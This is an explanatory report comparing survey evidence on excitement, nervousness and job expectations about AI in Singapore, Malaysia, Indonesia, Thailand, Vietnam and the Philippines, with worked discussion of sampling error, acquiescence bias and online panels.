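# How Singapore differs from its Southeast Asian neighbours on AI risk

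## Why compare Singapore with its neighbours, and what is being compared?

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people in Southeast Asia. Its larger neighbours, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines, together have some 600 million people and are far poorer. In surveys, Singaporeans are less excited about artificial intelligence (AI) than people in these countries, though not always more nervous. Singapore's government has worked closely with researchers who study the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. An expert meeting in Singapore in April 2025 produced the Singapore Consensus, a report on global research priorities for AI safety.

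The comparison is attractive because the six countries have much in common. All belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and people in all of them can use many of the same chatbots and apps, mostly from American and Chinese companies. If attitudes still differ, the cause probably lies in the countries and not in the technology. But Singapore is unusual in many ways at once, most obviously in its wealth, which makes the cause hard to identify.

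### Population and income

Most such comparisons use statistics from two international lenders, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which favour different measures of income. The IMF usually reports gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what people and firms produce inside a country. The World Bank sorts countries by gross national income (GNI), which counts what a country's people and businesses earn, at home or abroad. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that the Bank converts GNI into dollars by a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates.

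The table uses GNI rather than GDP. The choice matters for Singapore because the profits of the many foreign companies there count towards its GDP but not its GNI. For 2024, the IMF (2025) put Singapore's GDP per head at $90,689, while the Manila Bulletin's *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025) put its GNI per head at $74,750.

| Country | Population (millions, rounded) | GNI per head, 2025 (US$) |
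|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.1 | about 82,000 |
| Malaysia | 35 | about 13,000 |
| Thailand | 72 | about 7,800 |
| Vietnam | 101 | 4,970 |
| Indonesia | 290 | about 4,900 |
| Philippines | 115 | 4,850 |

The figures for Vietnam and the Philippines are the World Bank's own, as reported in *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status* (Ang, 2026). The other four are approximate, calculated by dividing each country's total GNI for 2025, as listed in Thairath Online's *World Bank Reports Thailands Strong Economic Base in ASEAN* (2026), by its population.

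Singapore's GNI per head is about six times Malaysia's and about seventeen times that of the Philippines. GNI per head includes company profits and government revenue, so it is well above what a typical resident takes home. Singapore and Vietnam have almost the same total GNI, $501.8 billion and $500.2 billion, but Singapore has about a sixteenth of Vietnam's population.

The five larger neighbours also differ from one another in income. All are now in the World Bank's upper-middle-income group, which for 2025 runs from $4,636 to $14,375 per head. Malaysia is near the top of that band and has been in it for 37 years, as Ang notes, while Vietnam and the Philippines entered it only in July 2026. The order of the three poorest means little. The IMF projects that Vietnam's GDP per head will overtake Indonesia's in 2026, at $5,259 against $5,153, and Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's nominal per capita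 GDP projected to surpass Indonesia's in 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to a weaker Indonesian currency.

### Three meanings of "attitude to AI risk"

A person who says that AI is risky may be expressing a feeling about AI products, an expectation of everyday harm, or a belief about catastrophe, and can have any one of these without the others.

Surveys usually measure nervousness about AI by asking people whether they agree with a statement, such as that products and services using AI make them nervous. The nervous share is the percentage who agree. The excited share is the percentage who agree that these products and services make them excited. People respond to each statement separately, so they can agree with both. Net excitement is the excited share minus the nervous share, in percentage points.

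Excitement and nervousness about AI can rise together, so they are not two ends of one scale. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that the nervous share in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in the data, while the excited share rose by 2 points. We also can't tell from the nervous share what people are nervous about. One respondent may be thinking of privacy, another of a child's homework, and a third of a chatbot that gave bad medical advice.

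An expectation of everyday harm is a forecast, such as that AI will bring more scams or fewer jobs. Stanford HAI reports that 64% of the US public expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more, compared with 39% and 19% of AI experts. A person can expect job losses and still enjoy using AI, particularly if the jobs belong to other people, or feel uneasy whenever a chatbot answers the phone but expect no great change in employment.

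Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. To measure belief in it, a survey has to name such an outcome and ask how likely it is, or at least how much it worries the respondent. Those two questions can get very different answers, since a person who puts the chance of disaster at 5% may find that intolerable or too small to worry about. Many respondents will also be new to the idea, so their answers may depend more on the wording than on any settled belief.

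Most surveys measure the feeling, because questions about products are short, they make sense to people who have never thought about AI policy, and a polling firm can repeat them every year in thirty countries. The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling firm Ipsos and the main source of comparable figures for the region, asks mostly about products and services.

This creates a mismatch with the government side of the comparison. Much of the international work on AI safety concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the catastrophic risks they might pose. Governments often do this work through an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests AI systems and researches their risks. A government can fund research on loss of control without contradicting citizens who are cheerful about chatbots, because the citizens have answered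 a different question. Similarly, if few Singaporeans said they were excited, that would not show that they share their government's interest in frontier AI safety.

### How to read the surveys

Most of the cross-country surveys use online panels. A polling firm or its supplier recruits people who agree to take surveys from time to time, usually for a small reward. For each survey, the firm invites some of these people and fills quotas so that the sample has roughly the right mix of ages, sexes and regions. It then weights the answers. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 8% of the sample, each young man's answer counts for 1.25. This method is quick and cheap, and the same questionnaire can run in many countries in the same fortnight. But the respondents are volunteers rather than a random sample of the whole population, and weighting can correct only for traits the firm has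 measured.

The margin of error describes how far a survey result is likely to stray from the true figure simply because the firm asked some people and not everybody. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* agree, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way with 500 respondents and about 3.1 with 1,000. The margin on a difference between two countries is larger because both figures have sampling error. With 500 people in each country, it is about 6.2 points, so a four-point gap between Singapore and Malaysia in a single survey of that size could easily be due to chance.

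Net excitement is even noisier. Suppose that 60% of a sample of 500 are excited and 50% are nervous, with 30% agreeing to both statements. Net excitement is then 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and the margin for a comparison between two such countries is nearly 9 points. All of these calculations assume random sampling. For online panels, they are a rough guide to chance error and leave out any error that comes from who joins the panel.

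That second kind of error can be large in Southeast Asia. A connected sample is an online survey sample that is more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. In a hypothetical country, 60% of adults resemble the members of an online panel and 40%, mostly rural and poorer, do not. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are excited about AI, the true excited share is 62%, but the survey will show about 70%. Surveying more people from the same panel will not reduce this error. Weighting by age and sex will not reduce it much either, since a 30-year-old in Jakarta, the Indonesian capital, may see AI differently from a 30-year-old in a fishing village.

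It is hard to know in advance which way the error runs. People who are online may be keener on AI because they use it more, or warier because it threatens office work before farming. Singapore is entirely urban, so a sample there cannot be too urban, although it can still be too educated or too affluent. In Indonesia or the Philippines, a sample can be all three. A survey may therefore compare something close to the general public in one country with a fairly narrow part of it in another.

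Acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown, can also distort comparisons between countries. Some agree out of politeness, and others because it is the quickest way to finish. If a fraction *a* of respondents agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely, a true share *t* shows up in the survey as *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*. Suppose exactly half the people in each of two countries are excited about AI. If 5% of respondents in one country and 20% in the other agree with everything, the survey will show excited shares of 52.5% and 60%. This 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many respondents agree with everything.

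Acquiescence raises the nervous share in the same way, which is the main reason for looking at net excitement as well as the two shares. If the true nervous share in both countries is 40%, true net excitement is 10 points, and the survey finds 9.5 in the first country and 8 in the second. Subtraction removes most of the false gap, but it also pulls both figures slightly towards zero. When a country has high excited and nervous shares, its people may be agreeing out of habit or may really have mixed feelings, and we can't tell which from the two shares alone. Questions that make people choose between opposing statements avoid much of this problem. Translation adds some doubt too, since the word for "nervous" may be stronger or weaker in Thai or Vietnamese than in English.

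### Three candidate explanations

Income is the most obvious possible explanation for these differences. People in a poorer country may be excited about AI because they hope it will bring things they lack, such as better-paid work or easier access to a doctor. People in a rich country already have more of these things, and more of them hold office jobs that AI might change. Income could also explain what governments do, since a rich government can pay for research into dangers that have not yet arrived, while a poorer one may have more urgent uses for the money.

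The next candidate explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions through money, expertise and working institutions. It overlaps with income, but a rich state can be badly run and a middle-income state can have one or two excellent agencies. On this account, Singapore takes part in frontier AI safety because it has officials and scientists who can do the work. Capacity might also affect the public, since people who trust their government to control a technology may have less reason to be nervous about it, whatever they think of the technology itself.

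Elite framing is the way leaders, officials, experts and media present an issue, including which risks they name or leave out. Most people have no direct knowledge of what frontier AI can do, so they may form their views from what they hear. The public may see AI as an opportunity if ministers and newspapers present it mainly as a source of growth, and may be less enthusiastic if they also discuss lost jobs or loss of control. Public opinion could also shape the framing, with politicians saying what they believe voters already think.

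These explanations are hard to separate with six countries, one of which is very different from the others. Any feature found only in Singapore, such as its income or size, will coincide with any attitude found only there, whether or not it is the cause. Differences among the larger neighbours are therefore valuable evidence. Malaysia's income per head is more than two and a half times that of the Philippines, so if income drives attitudes, attitudes should also differ somewhat between those two countries.

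## Is Singapore's public more cautious about AI?

Singaporeans are more cautious about AI by regional standards, but this shows more in lower excitement than in greater nervousness. They are less excited about AI products than Malaysians, Indonesians and Thais, and in 2026 they were also less hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. Only Indonesians are clearly less nervous than Singaporeans. Singaporeans are still more enthusiastic about AI than Americans, Australians or western Europeans.

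The most recent figures come from Ipsos' *AI Monitor* (2026), which interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It included about 500 people each in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but did not cover other Southeast Asian countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines.

All four samples cover the more connected part of the population. Malay Mail (2026) mentioned this limitation when it reported the Malaysian results. According to Ipsos' *AI is making Singaporeans and most Asian markets nervous about job security*, the 2023 Singapore sample was also limited to citizens aged 21 to 74, which leaves out the city's many foreign workers.

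| % of respondents, 2026 | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me excited | 61 | 71 | 76 | 77 |
| AI products and services make me nervous | 58 | 53 | 43 | 61 |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 68 | 70 | 77 | 74 |
| AI will make the job market better | 25 | 41 | 37 | 45 |
| AI will make my own job better (workers) | 35 | 49 | 60 | 54 |
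| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years (workers) | 45 | 60 | 56 | 64 |

The first three rows are statements that respondents agree or disagree with. For the next two, respondents say whether things will get better, get worse or stay the same over the next three to five years.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

Ipsos says a sample of 500 is accurate to within about 5 points, so a gap between two such samples could be due to sampling error unless it exceeds about 7 points (√(5² + 5²)).

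The share of people excited about AI is lower in Singapore than in Malaysia (by 10 points), Indonesia (15) and Thailand (16), and all three gaps are large enough to count. The share who are nervous is 15 points higher than in Indonesia, but the differences from Malaysia (5 points higher) and Thailand (3 points lower) are too small to count. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks is clearly lower only in comparison with Indonesia, by 9 points. It is 6 points lower than in Thailand and 2 points lower than in Malaysia.

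In Singapore, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI is 7 points higher than the share who are excited about it. In each of the three neighbours, the two shares are within 3 points of each other. Some Singaporeans evidently think AI is worth having without finding it exciting, so "cautious" may be too strong a word for them.

Net excitement puts the two feelings together:

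- Singapore: 61 − 58 = +3
- Malaysia: 71 − 53 = +18
- Indonesia: 76 − 43 = +33
- Thailand: 77 − 61 = +16

The margin of error for the gap in net excitement between two countries is wider, at roughly 10 points, assuming that excitement and nervousness are statistically independent. Singapore is 13 points below Thailand, 15 below Malaysia and 30 below Indonesia. All three gaps exceed that margin, so Singapore does appear to rank lowest.

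Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can't fully explain the difference between Singaporeans and Malaysians. Suppose that Singaporeans all answer sincerely and that the true share of excited Malaysians is 61%, the same as in Singapore. For Ipsos to find 71% in Malaysia, about 26% of Malaysians would have to agree with every statement. Those people would also agree that AI makes them nervous. Among the remaining Malaysians, only about 37% would be nervous, against 58% of Singaporeans. Malaysians would then be as excited as Singaporeans but much less nervous.

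The panels are a more serious worry, because we don't know what people outside them think. Suppose, for illustration, that Ipsos' sample represents 60% of Indonesian adults. For Indonesia as a whole to be no more excited than Singapore, the excited share among the other 40% would have to be about 39% or lower. That is close to the level in Australia and New Zealand, which are among the least enthusiastic countries in the survey. This is possible if most rural Indonesians have no feelings about AI, but it would require a very large divide within the country. For Malaysia, the same assumption gives 46%, which is more plausible. The gap between Singapore and Malaysia is therefore less secure than the gap between Singapore and Indonesia, though both are larger than chance would explain.

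Age may also explain part of the difference. In the 2023 survey, Ipsos found that 77% of Singaporeans under 35 were excited about AI, compared with 55% of those over 50. Weighting makes an older country's sample older and, on this evidence, less excited. Singaporeans under 35 were about as excited that year as Malaysians, Indonesians and Thais of all ages. However, Ipsos (2025) compared 30 countries and concluded that the differences between them did not mostly follow median age. Age could still contribute to the difference between Singapore and its neighbours.

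### Thais are just as nervous

Measured by nervousness, Thais are at least as cautious about AI as Singaporeans. In 2026, 61% of Thais said that AI products made them nervous, against 58% of Singaporeans, and the two countries have been close since 2023. Averaged over four yearly surveys, the nervous share is 57% in Thailand, 56% in Singapore, 53% in Malaysia and 46% in Indonesia. Of these four countries, only Indonesia stands out, for its low nervousness.

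Thais also differ from Singaporeans in how many are excited about AI. In Thailand, 77% are excited and 61% are nervous. These shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of Thais must be both. In Singapore the minimum is 19%. The true overlap is probably larger in both countries. Ipsos' *Thailand and AI in 2026* (2026) treats the Thai result as an example of a worldwide pattern in which people feel "wonder" and "worry" about AI at the same time.

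Singaporeans are about as nervous about AI as Thais but much less excited, which doesn't fit a simple account of a wary Singapore among carefree neighbours. Indians are much like Thais in being both nervous and enthusiastic. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) reports that 79% of Indians are excited and 63% are nervous. Nervousness alone therefore doesn't explain why Singaporeans are so much less excited.

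Expected impact and self-rated understanding of AI do not explain why Singapore and Malaysia are 10 points apart on excitement, because the two countries are close on both measures. In 2025, 80% of people in each country expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, slightly below Thailand (82%) and Indonesia (84%). That year, 74% of Singaporeans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, compared with 70% of Malaysians, 79% of Thais and 91% of Indonesians. People rated their own understanding, so the Indonesian figure may partly reflect confidence.

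### Singaporeans expect to keep their jobs, but are gloomy about the job market

The largest gaps in the 2026 survey concern work. In Singapore, 25% of people expect AI to make the job market better, 12 points below Indonesia, 16 below Malaysia and 20 below Thailand. This was not an agree-or-disagree question, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content cannot have produced these gaps.

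Singaporean workers are also the least likely to expect AI to improve their jobs, at 35%, which is 14 points below the next-lowest country, Malaysia. Ipsos asks this question only of people with a job, so the samples are smaller. If three-quarters of each sample were working, the margin of error on the difference between two countries would be about 8 points rather than 7, which is still smaller than Singapore's gap with Malaysia.

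Despite their pessimism, workers in Singapore are less likely than those in the other three countries to think that AI will replace their current job within five years. The share is 45% in Singapore, 56% in Indonesia, 60% in Malaysia and 64% in Thailand, and Singapore's gap with each country is larger than the margin of error for workers.

Different readings of the word "replace" may explain part of the puzzle. In Thailand, 64% of workers expect AI to replace their current job and 54% expect it to make their job better. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of Thai workers appear to expect both. The minimum is 16% in Indonesia and 9% in Malaysia. In Singapore the two shares add up to only 80%, so it is possible that no workers expect both. Some workers may take "replace my current job" to mean that AI will do their present work and they will move on to something better. If that reading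 is more common in Thailand than in Singapore, Thailand's 64% measures expected disruption more than fear.

People can also feel safe themselves and still worry about others. A Singaporean with an established career may expect to keep it but think that AI will leave fewer openings for her children. This is only a possible reading, because Ipsos did not ask about it. People in all four countries rate their own prospects above those of the job market, by 10 points in Singapore, 8 in Malaysia, 9 in Thailand and 23 in Indonesia. The average across the 32 countries is 11. Singaporeans are therefore not unusual in expecting to do better than others, but they rate both their own prospects and the job market's unusually low.

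In 2023, Katharine Zhou, who then ran Ipsos in Singapore, described unemployment as a leading worry for many people there, alongside the cost of city life. In 2025, 57% of Singaporeans expected AI to improve the national economy, the highest share in any of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed that year, but only 39% expected it to improve the job market. Many seem to have expected AI to bring growth without creating many jobs. In Thailand, the two shares were much closer together, at 54% for the economy and 51% for jobs.

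That result also weakens one of Ipsos' explanations. In 2025 the firm observed that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies. Singapore expected this more than any other country surveyed, but was less excited than Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Pessimism about jobs may not explain Singaporeans' lack of excitement either. In South Korea, only 14% of people think AI will improve the job market and 55% think it will make it worse, but 74% are excited about AI products. South Koreans are more pessimistic than Singaporeans about jobs but more excited about the technology, so pessimism about jobs does not by itself lead to low excitement.

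### How attitudes have changed since 2023

The series for the four countries starts in 2023. An earlier Ipsos survey, conducted in late 2021 and reported in *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022), included only Malaysia among the four. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Ipsos (2024), and those for 2025 come from Ipsos' 2025 report.

| % of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
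|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excited** | | | | |
| Singapore | 65 | 64 | 67 | 61 |
| Malaysia | 74 | 68 | 77 | 71 |
| Indonesia | 75 | 76 | 80 | 76 |
| Thailand | 80 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
| **Nervous** | | | | |
| Singapore | 53 | 56 | 58 | 58 |
| Malaysia | 55 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| Indonesia | 48 | 48 | 43 | 43 |
| Thailand | 57 | 52 | 58 | 61 |
| **Job market will be better** | | | | |
| Singapore | 37 | 34 | 39 | 25 |
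| Malaysia | 39 | 38 | 45 | 41 |
| Indonesia | 50 | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Thailand | 53 | 51 | 51 | 45 |
| **My own job will be better** | | | | |
| Singapore | 41 | 39 | 49 | 35 |
| Malaysia | 47 | 43 | 54 | 49 |
| Indonesia | 62 | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| Thailand | 66 | 52 | 60 | 54 |

Every year, Singapore has had the lowest share of people excited about AI among the four countries. This is better evidence than any single survey because each year's sample is new, so chance errors tend to cancel out. Over the four years, the share averages 64% in Singapore and 72.5% in Malaysia, the next lowest. That gap of about 8 points has a margin of error of 3.5 points, half the usual 7 for a single year. Averaging does not remove any bias in the survey panels.

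Net excitement in Singapore fell from +12 in 2023 to +3 in 2026, with readings of +8 and +9 in between. Over the same period, it barely changed in Malaysia (+19 to +18), fell in Thailand (+23 to +16) and rose in Indonesia (+27 to +33). The gap between Indonesia and Singapore therefore doubled, from 15 points to 30. Indonesia's rise came more from falling nervousness than from growing excitement.

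Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people excited about AI products fell by 6 points in Singapore and Malaysia, 4 in Indonesia and 2 in Thailand. Each fall is within the margin of error on its own, but the average fall of 4.5 points is larger than the margin of about 3.5 on an average of four such changes. Excitement in these countries therefore probably declined a little. Singapore's fall was the same size as Malaysia's, so it is not a sign of new doubt about AI products specific to Singapore.

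Expectations about AI's effect on jobs worsened more in Singapore than in its neighbours. The share of Singaporeans expecting a better job market fell by 14 points in a year, twice the margin of error, compared with 10 points in Indonesia, 6 in Thailand and 4 in Malaysia. The share of Singaporean workers expecting AI to improve their own job also fell by 14 points, compared with 2 to 6 points elsewhere.

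The size of the fall depends on the starting year, because 2025 was Singapore's most hopeful year on both questions. Measured from 2024, the fall is 9 points for the job market and only 4 for people's own jobs. People are therefore clearly more pessimistic about the job market than in either year, but their view of their own jobs may just have returned to about its 2024 level. Another survey is needed to show whether 25% is a new level or a low reading.

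The share of Singaporean workers who expect AI to replace their job rose from 41% in 2023 to 43% and then 50%, before falling to 45% in 2026, the year when hopes for the job market collapsed. The 5-point drop is within the margin of error, but one might have expected this fear to rise that year, and the figures show no sign that it did.

### Cautious compared with whom?

Singapore's public looks hesitant about AI only when compared with some of the most enthusiastic countries in the world. In 2026, 61% of Singaporeans were excited about AI products, compared with an average of 51% across the 32 countries surveyed, 38% in western Europe and 33% in the United States. 68% of Singaporeans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, well above the overall average of 55% and just below the 71% average for the eight Asian countries in the survey. The figure was 44% in western Europe and 38% in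 the United States.

Australians and New Zealanders were warier of AI than Singaporeans in the same survey. In Australia, 36% were excited and 67% nervous, a net excitement of −31. In New Zealand, 40% were excited and 65% nervous, a net of −25. Singapore's net excitement of +3 is about as far above New Zealand's as it is below Indonesia's.

Ipsos regards its American, Australian and most of its western European samples as representative of adults under 75, but its Singapore sample as "connected", meaning more educated and affluent than the general population. If such Singaporeans are keener on AI than the rest, the true gap with the West is smaller than the survey suggests. But the share of people excited about AI is 28 points higher in Singapore than in America, and sampling bias is unlikely to explain all of that, because Singapore is small, rich and entirely urban, which limits how much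 the sample can differ from the population.

Singapore's middle position is particularly clear in the 2025 survey, in which Ipsos asked whether AI would improve seven things. On six of them, Singaporeans were less hopeful than the other three Southeast Asian publics but more hopeful than the 30-country average. On the seventh, the economy, they were the most hopeful of all.

| % expecting AI to make it better, 2025 | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand | 30-country average |
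|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time it takes to get things done | 64 | 69 | 80 | 69 | 55 |
| The economy | 57 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 34 |
| My entertainment options | 56 | 61 | 68 | 75 | 49 |
| My own job (workers) | 49 | 54 | 62 | 60 | 38 |
| My health | 45 | 50 | 60 | 59 | 38 |
| The job market | 39 | 45 | 47 | 51 | 31 |
| Disinformation on the internet | 34 | 40 | 50 | 51 | 29 |

Many of the gaps between Singapore and Malaysia in this table are 5 or 6 points, too small to mean much on their own. Their consistency is stronger evidence, but weaker than it appears, because the same 500 people in each country answered every question, and a sample that happened to include too many pessimists would look pessimistic throughout.

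The row on disinformation is the closest the table comes to a question about harm. Singaporeans were almost evenly divided, with 34% expecting AI to improve matters and 33% expecting it to make them worse. In Indonesia and Thailand, more than twice as many people expected an improvement as expected things to get worse. The reason for that optimism is unclear, since AI makes false material cheaper to produce, but some respondents may have been thinking of AI as a way to detect it.

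By 2026, Singaporeans were no longer more optimistic than the world average about AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, Singapore was 8 points above the average on the job market and 11 points above on people's own jobs. In 2026, it was 4 points below on the job market (25% against 29%) and 5 points below on people's own jobs (35% against 40%). These gaps are too small to show that Singaporeans are more pessimistic than the world at large. Readings based on the 2025 survey are therefore out of date on this point, including Stanford HAI's, which grouped Singapore with China, Indonesia and Thailand as countries with relatively positive expectations about AI and jobs.

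## Do other surveys agree, and do any ask about catastrophe?

Other surveys mostly support Ipsos' finding that Singaporeans are less enthusiastic about AI than people in neighbouring countries, and they suggest the gap extends to Vietnam. The evidence on the Philippines is weaker. Some company surveys describe Singaporeans as among the world's most optimistic about AI, but these compare Singapore with a worldwide average or with Western countries rather than with its neighbours. None of these surveys shows how many people in the region believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

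### What workers in the region think

Milieu Insight, a market research firm, surveyed 500 working professionals in each of the six countries between 2 and 10 February 2026. Unlike Ipsos, it included Vietnam and the Philippines. Milieu Insight's *SEA Workers Fear AI Over-Dependence More Than Job Loss* (2026) reports that 54% of these workers were optimistic about AI's broader impact (41% "somewhat" and 13% "very"). Vietnam had the largest share of optimists, at 66%, followed by Thailand at 58%. Singapore had the largest share of pessimists, at 15%. A separate summary, Milieu Insight's *The Human Edge in AI and Work*, gives 65% for Vietnam, which may be due to rounding.

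Vietnamese workers were the most optimistic and Singaporean workers the most pessimistic, but only 15% of the Singaporeans were pessimistic. Singapore's lead in pessimism may also be due to chance. With 500 people per country, the difference would exceed the margin of error only if the next most pessimistic country were at about 10% or lower.

The evidence for a gap in optimism is stronger. All six samples are the same size, so the overall figure of 54% is the average of the six countries. With Vietnam at 66% and Thailand at 58%, the other four must average about 50%. None of the four can be above Thailand, so Singapore's optimistic share is at least 8 points below Vietnam's, which is more than chance would explain. Singapore's share could still be close to Thailand's.

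A second survey covers Singapore and four of its larger neighbours. In June 2026 the Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, reported that Vietnamese workers were the keenest on AI in Southeast Asia and that Singaporeans were among the most sceptical (See, 2026). The figures almost certainly come from ADP Research, part of the American payroll company ADP. The newspaper story, *Vietnam workers keenest on AI in South-east Asia*, and ADP's own report, *People at Work 2026* (Northup, Hayes and Richardson, 2026), both give 36% as the share of Vietnamese workers who use generative AI "nearly every day". ADP published its Singapore results within a day of the story.

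ADP surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets, not including Malaysia, between 21 July and 4 August 2025. Its results were therefore almost a year old when the newspaper reported them. The first two rows of the table below are from Milieu Insight and the other three are from ADP.

| % of workers | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand | Vietnam | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
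| Concerned about over-dependence on AI | 49 | 49 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 53 |
| Concerned about job loss | 39 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 24 | 42 |
| Use generative AI nearly every day | 23 | – | 29 | 27 | 36 | 22 |
| Have not tried generative AI | 8 | – | 6 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Strongly agree that their job is safe | 15 | – | 20 | 24 | 18 | 23 |

Vietnam stands out in both surveys for heavy use of AI, and in Milieu Insight's for little concern about jobs. The Philippines looks more like Singapore. Filipino workers use AI about as often as Singaporeans and are at least as concerned about losing jobs to it, although more of them feel secure in their own jobs. These surveys don't show that Filipinos are much keener on AI than Singaporeans.

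The "nearly every day" row measures use, which is a poor substitute for enthusiasm. A worker may use AI daily because her employer insists on it, or never use it because her job doesn't involve it. When ADP asked workers in Singapore whether AI would have a positive effect on their job responsibilities in the next year, only 15% strongly agreed, according to its *Almost One in Four Singapore Workers Use AI Nearly Daily* (2026). The share was 22% among people who described their work as using expertise to create something new and 7% among those doing repetitive tasks.

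ADP reports only those who *strongly* agree, so its figures depend partly on how willing people are to choose the strongest answer. If 60% of workers in each of two countries believe their job is safe, but 25% of that group choose "strongly agree" in the first country and 40% in the second, ADP will report 15% and 24%, the same as its figures for Singapore and Thailand. The lowest figures in the survey are from Japan (5%), South Korea (9%) and Taiwan (11%), which may reflect reluctance to give extreme answers as well as real insecurity. Differences in how readily people agree with any statement would also create a false gap between countries.

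ADP's result on job security also seems to conflict with that of Ipsos, which found Singaporean workers the least likely of four publics to expect AI to replace their job. But ADP asked whether the job was safe from elimination for any reason, including a recession or a company's move abroad. A worker can also think that AI probably won't take her job and still be far from certain that she will keep it.

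Milieu Insight's job question shows how much wording matters. The company asked workers how AI would affect their role over the next five years, and 41% said AI would assist them without replacing their core tasks. 26% expected significant parts of their role to be automated, and only 10% thought AI might replace their job entirely. In Ipsos' survey, at least 45% of workers in each country thought replacement likely. Ipsos asked only about replacement, so workers who expected large changes to their job may have chosen "likely" as the nearest answer.

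Human Resources Online's *Over-dependence on AI ranks as the top concern across Southeast Asian markets* covers the same data and describes over-dependence as the main worry of 53% of the workers. But the shares for over-dependence (53%), privacy (40%) and job loss (34%) add up to 127%, so many workers must have chosen more than one concern. Over-dependence was the most common worry, but not necessarily the main worry of half the workers.

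### Does more exposure make Singaporeans more cautious?

Milieu Insight attributes Singapore's caution to greater exposure to AI and more awareness of its risks. ADP's figures count against the exposure part. Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai workers all use AI more often than Singaporeans do, and two of those three countries were the most optimistic in Milieu Insight's survey. Worldwide, Northup and colleagues found that people who used AI more often were more optimistic about it. Optimism may lead people to use AI more, but either way there is no sign that heavy use makes workers wary.

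Some of the caution may be about employers. Milieu Insight's *Workers Want AI Training, But Not Everyone Is Getting It* (2026) reports that only 10% of workers in Singapore thought their organisation "very prepared" to expand its use of AI, the lowest share in the six countries, against 25% in Vietnam. In Singapore, 45% named employees' lack of technical skills as a barrier. Workers with this experience could think well of AI and still reasonably expect little from it at work.

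Singapore also resembles Thailand in its worry about jobs. BCG, a consulting firm, found that AI-related job fears in the Asia-Pacific region were highest in Thailand, South Korea and Singapore. Ipsos similarly found that Thais are about as nervous about AI as Singaporeans.

Even in Vietnam, people can be enthusiastic about using AI and still uneasy about it. EuroCham Vietnam's *AI Adoption Deepens in 2026, but Public Comfort Declines* (2026) describes a survey in 44 countries by WIN, an international network of market research firms. Compared with the previous survey, more people in Vietnam used AI every day and trusted the information it gave them, but fewer felt comfortable with AI as part of society. Concern about misinformation, privacy and job loss grew sharply.

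### Young Singaporeans are no longer clearly the keenest

In 2023, Ipsos found that Singaporeans under 35 were much more excited about AI than those over 50. Several surveys from 2026 give a different impression. *Singapore Gen Zs least keen on AI compared with peers across Asia* (Wong, 2026) reports a survey by Money Mind, a programme on the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Gen Z (people born from about the late 1990s onwards) were less keen on AI in Singapore than in the other Asian markets surveyed. Most still thought AI would be good for their careers, but they also expected it to raise employers' demands and force them to keep proving their value.

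The CNA result is weak evidence about the gap between Singapore and its neighbours, because "other Asian markets" could include places such as Japan or India, and "keen" could describe how much people use AI or how they feel about it. The result fits better with what other pollsters have found within Singapore. AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026) reports that under-35s in Singapore were also more likely to view AI's impact as negative. It cites a 27-year-old executive assistant who avoids AI for routine writing because checking and refining the text takes time.

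ADP's figures on AI use only partly agree with AsiaOne's. Among workers in Singapore, 20% of those aged 18 to 26 use AI nearly every day, compared with 25% of those aged 27 to 39 and 23% of those aged 40 to 54. The youngest workers use it slightly less, but the group that uses it most, those aged 27 to 39, includes many people under 35.

The clearest figures on careers come from Blackbox Research's *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), a survey of 1,533 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and over. It found that 52% were concerned that AI could harm their job or career prospects in the next few years, as were 60% of those aged 21 to 29.

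Young people may have become more doubtful since 2023, or they may enjoy AI products and still worry about what AI will do to entry-level jobs. The surveys used different questions, so we can't tell which from their results. Either way, age now seems a weaker explanation for Singapore's lower excitement, because the main evidence that older Singaporeans are less enthusiastic is three years old.

### Why some surveys call Singaporeans optimistic

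In July 2026, Salesforce, an American company that sells business software and AI tools, published *Singapore workers among world's least AI-sceptical, yet lowest in daily workplace adoption*. It classed 29% of desk workers in Singapore as AI sceptics, compared with 37% across all the countries surveyed and 53% in the United States, Britain and France. The polling firm YouGov conducted the survey between December 2025 and January 2026.

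The survey does not contradict Milieu Insight or Ipsos, because its 14 countries include none of Singapore's larger neighbours. The other Asian countries in it are India, Japan and Saudi Arabia. Ipsos also found Singaporeans much more positive than Americans and western Europeans.

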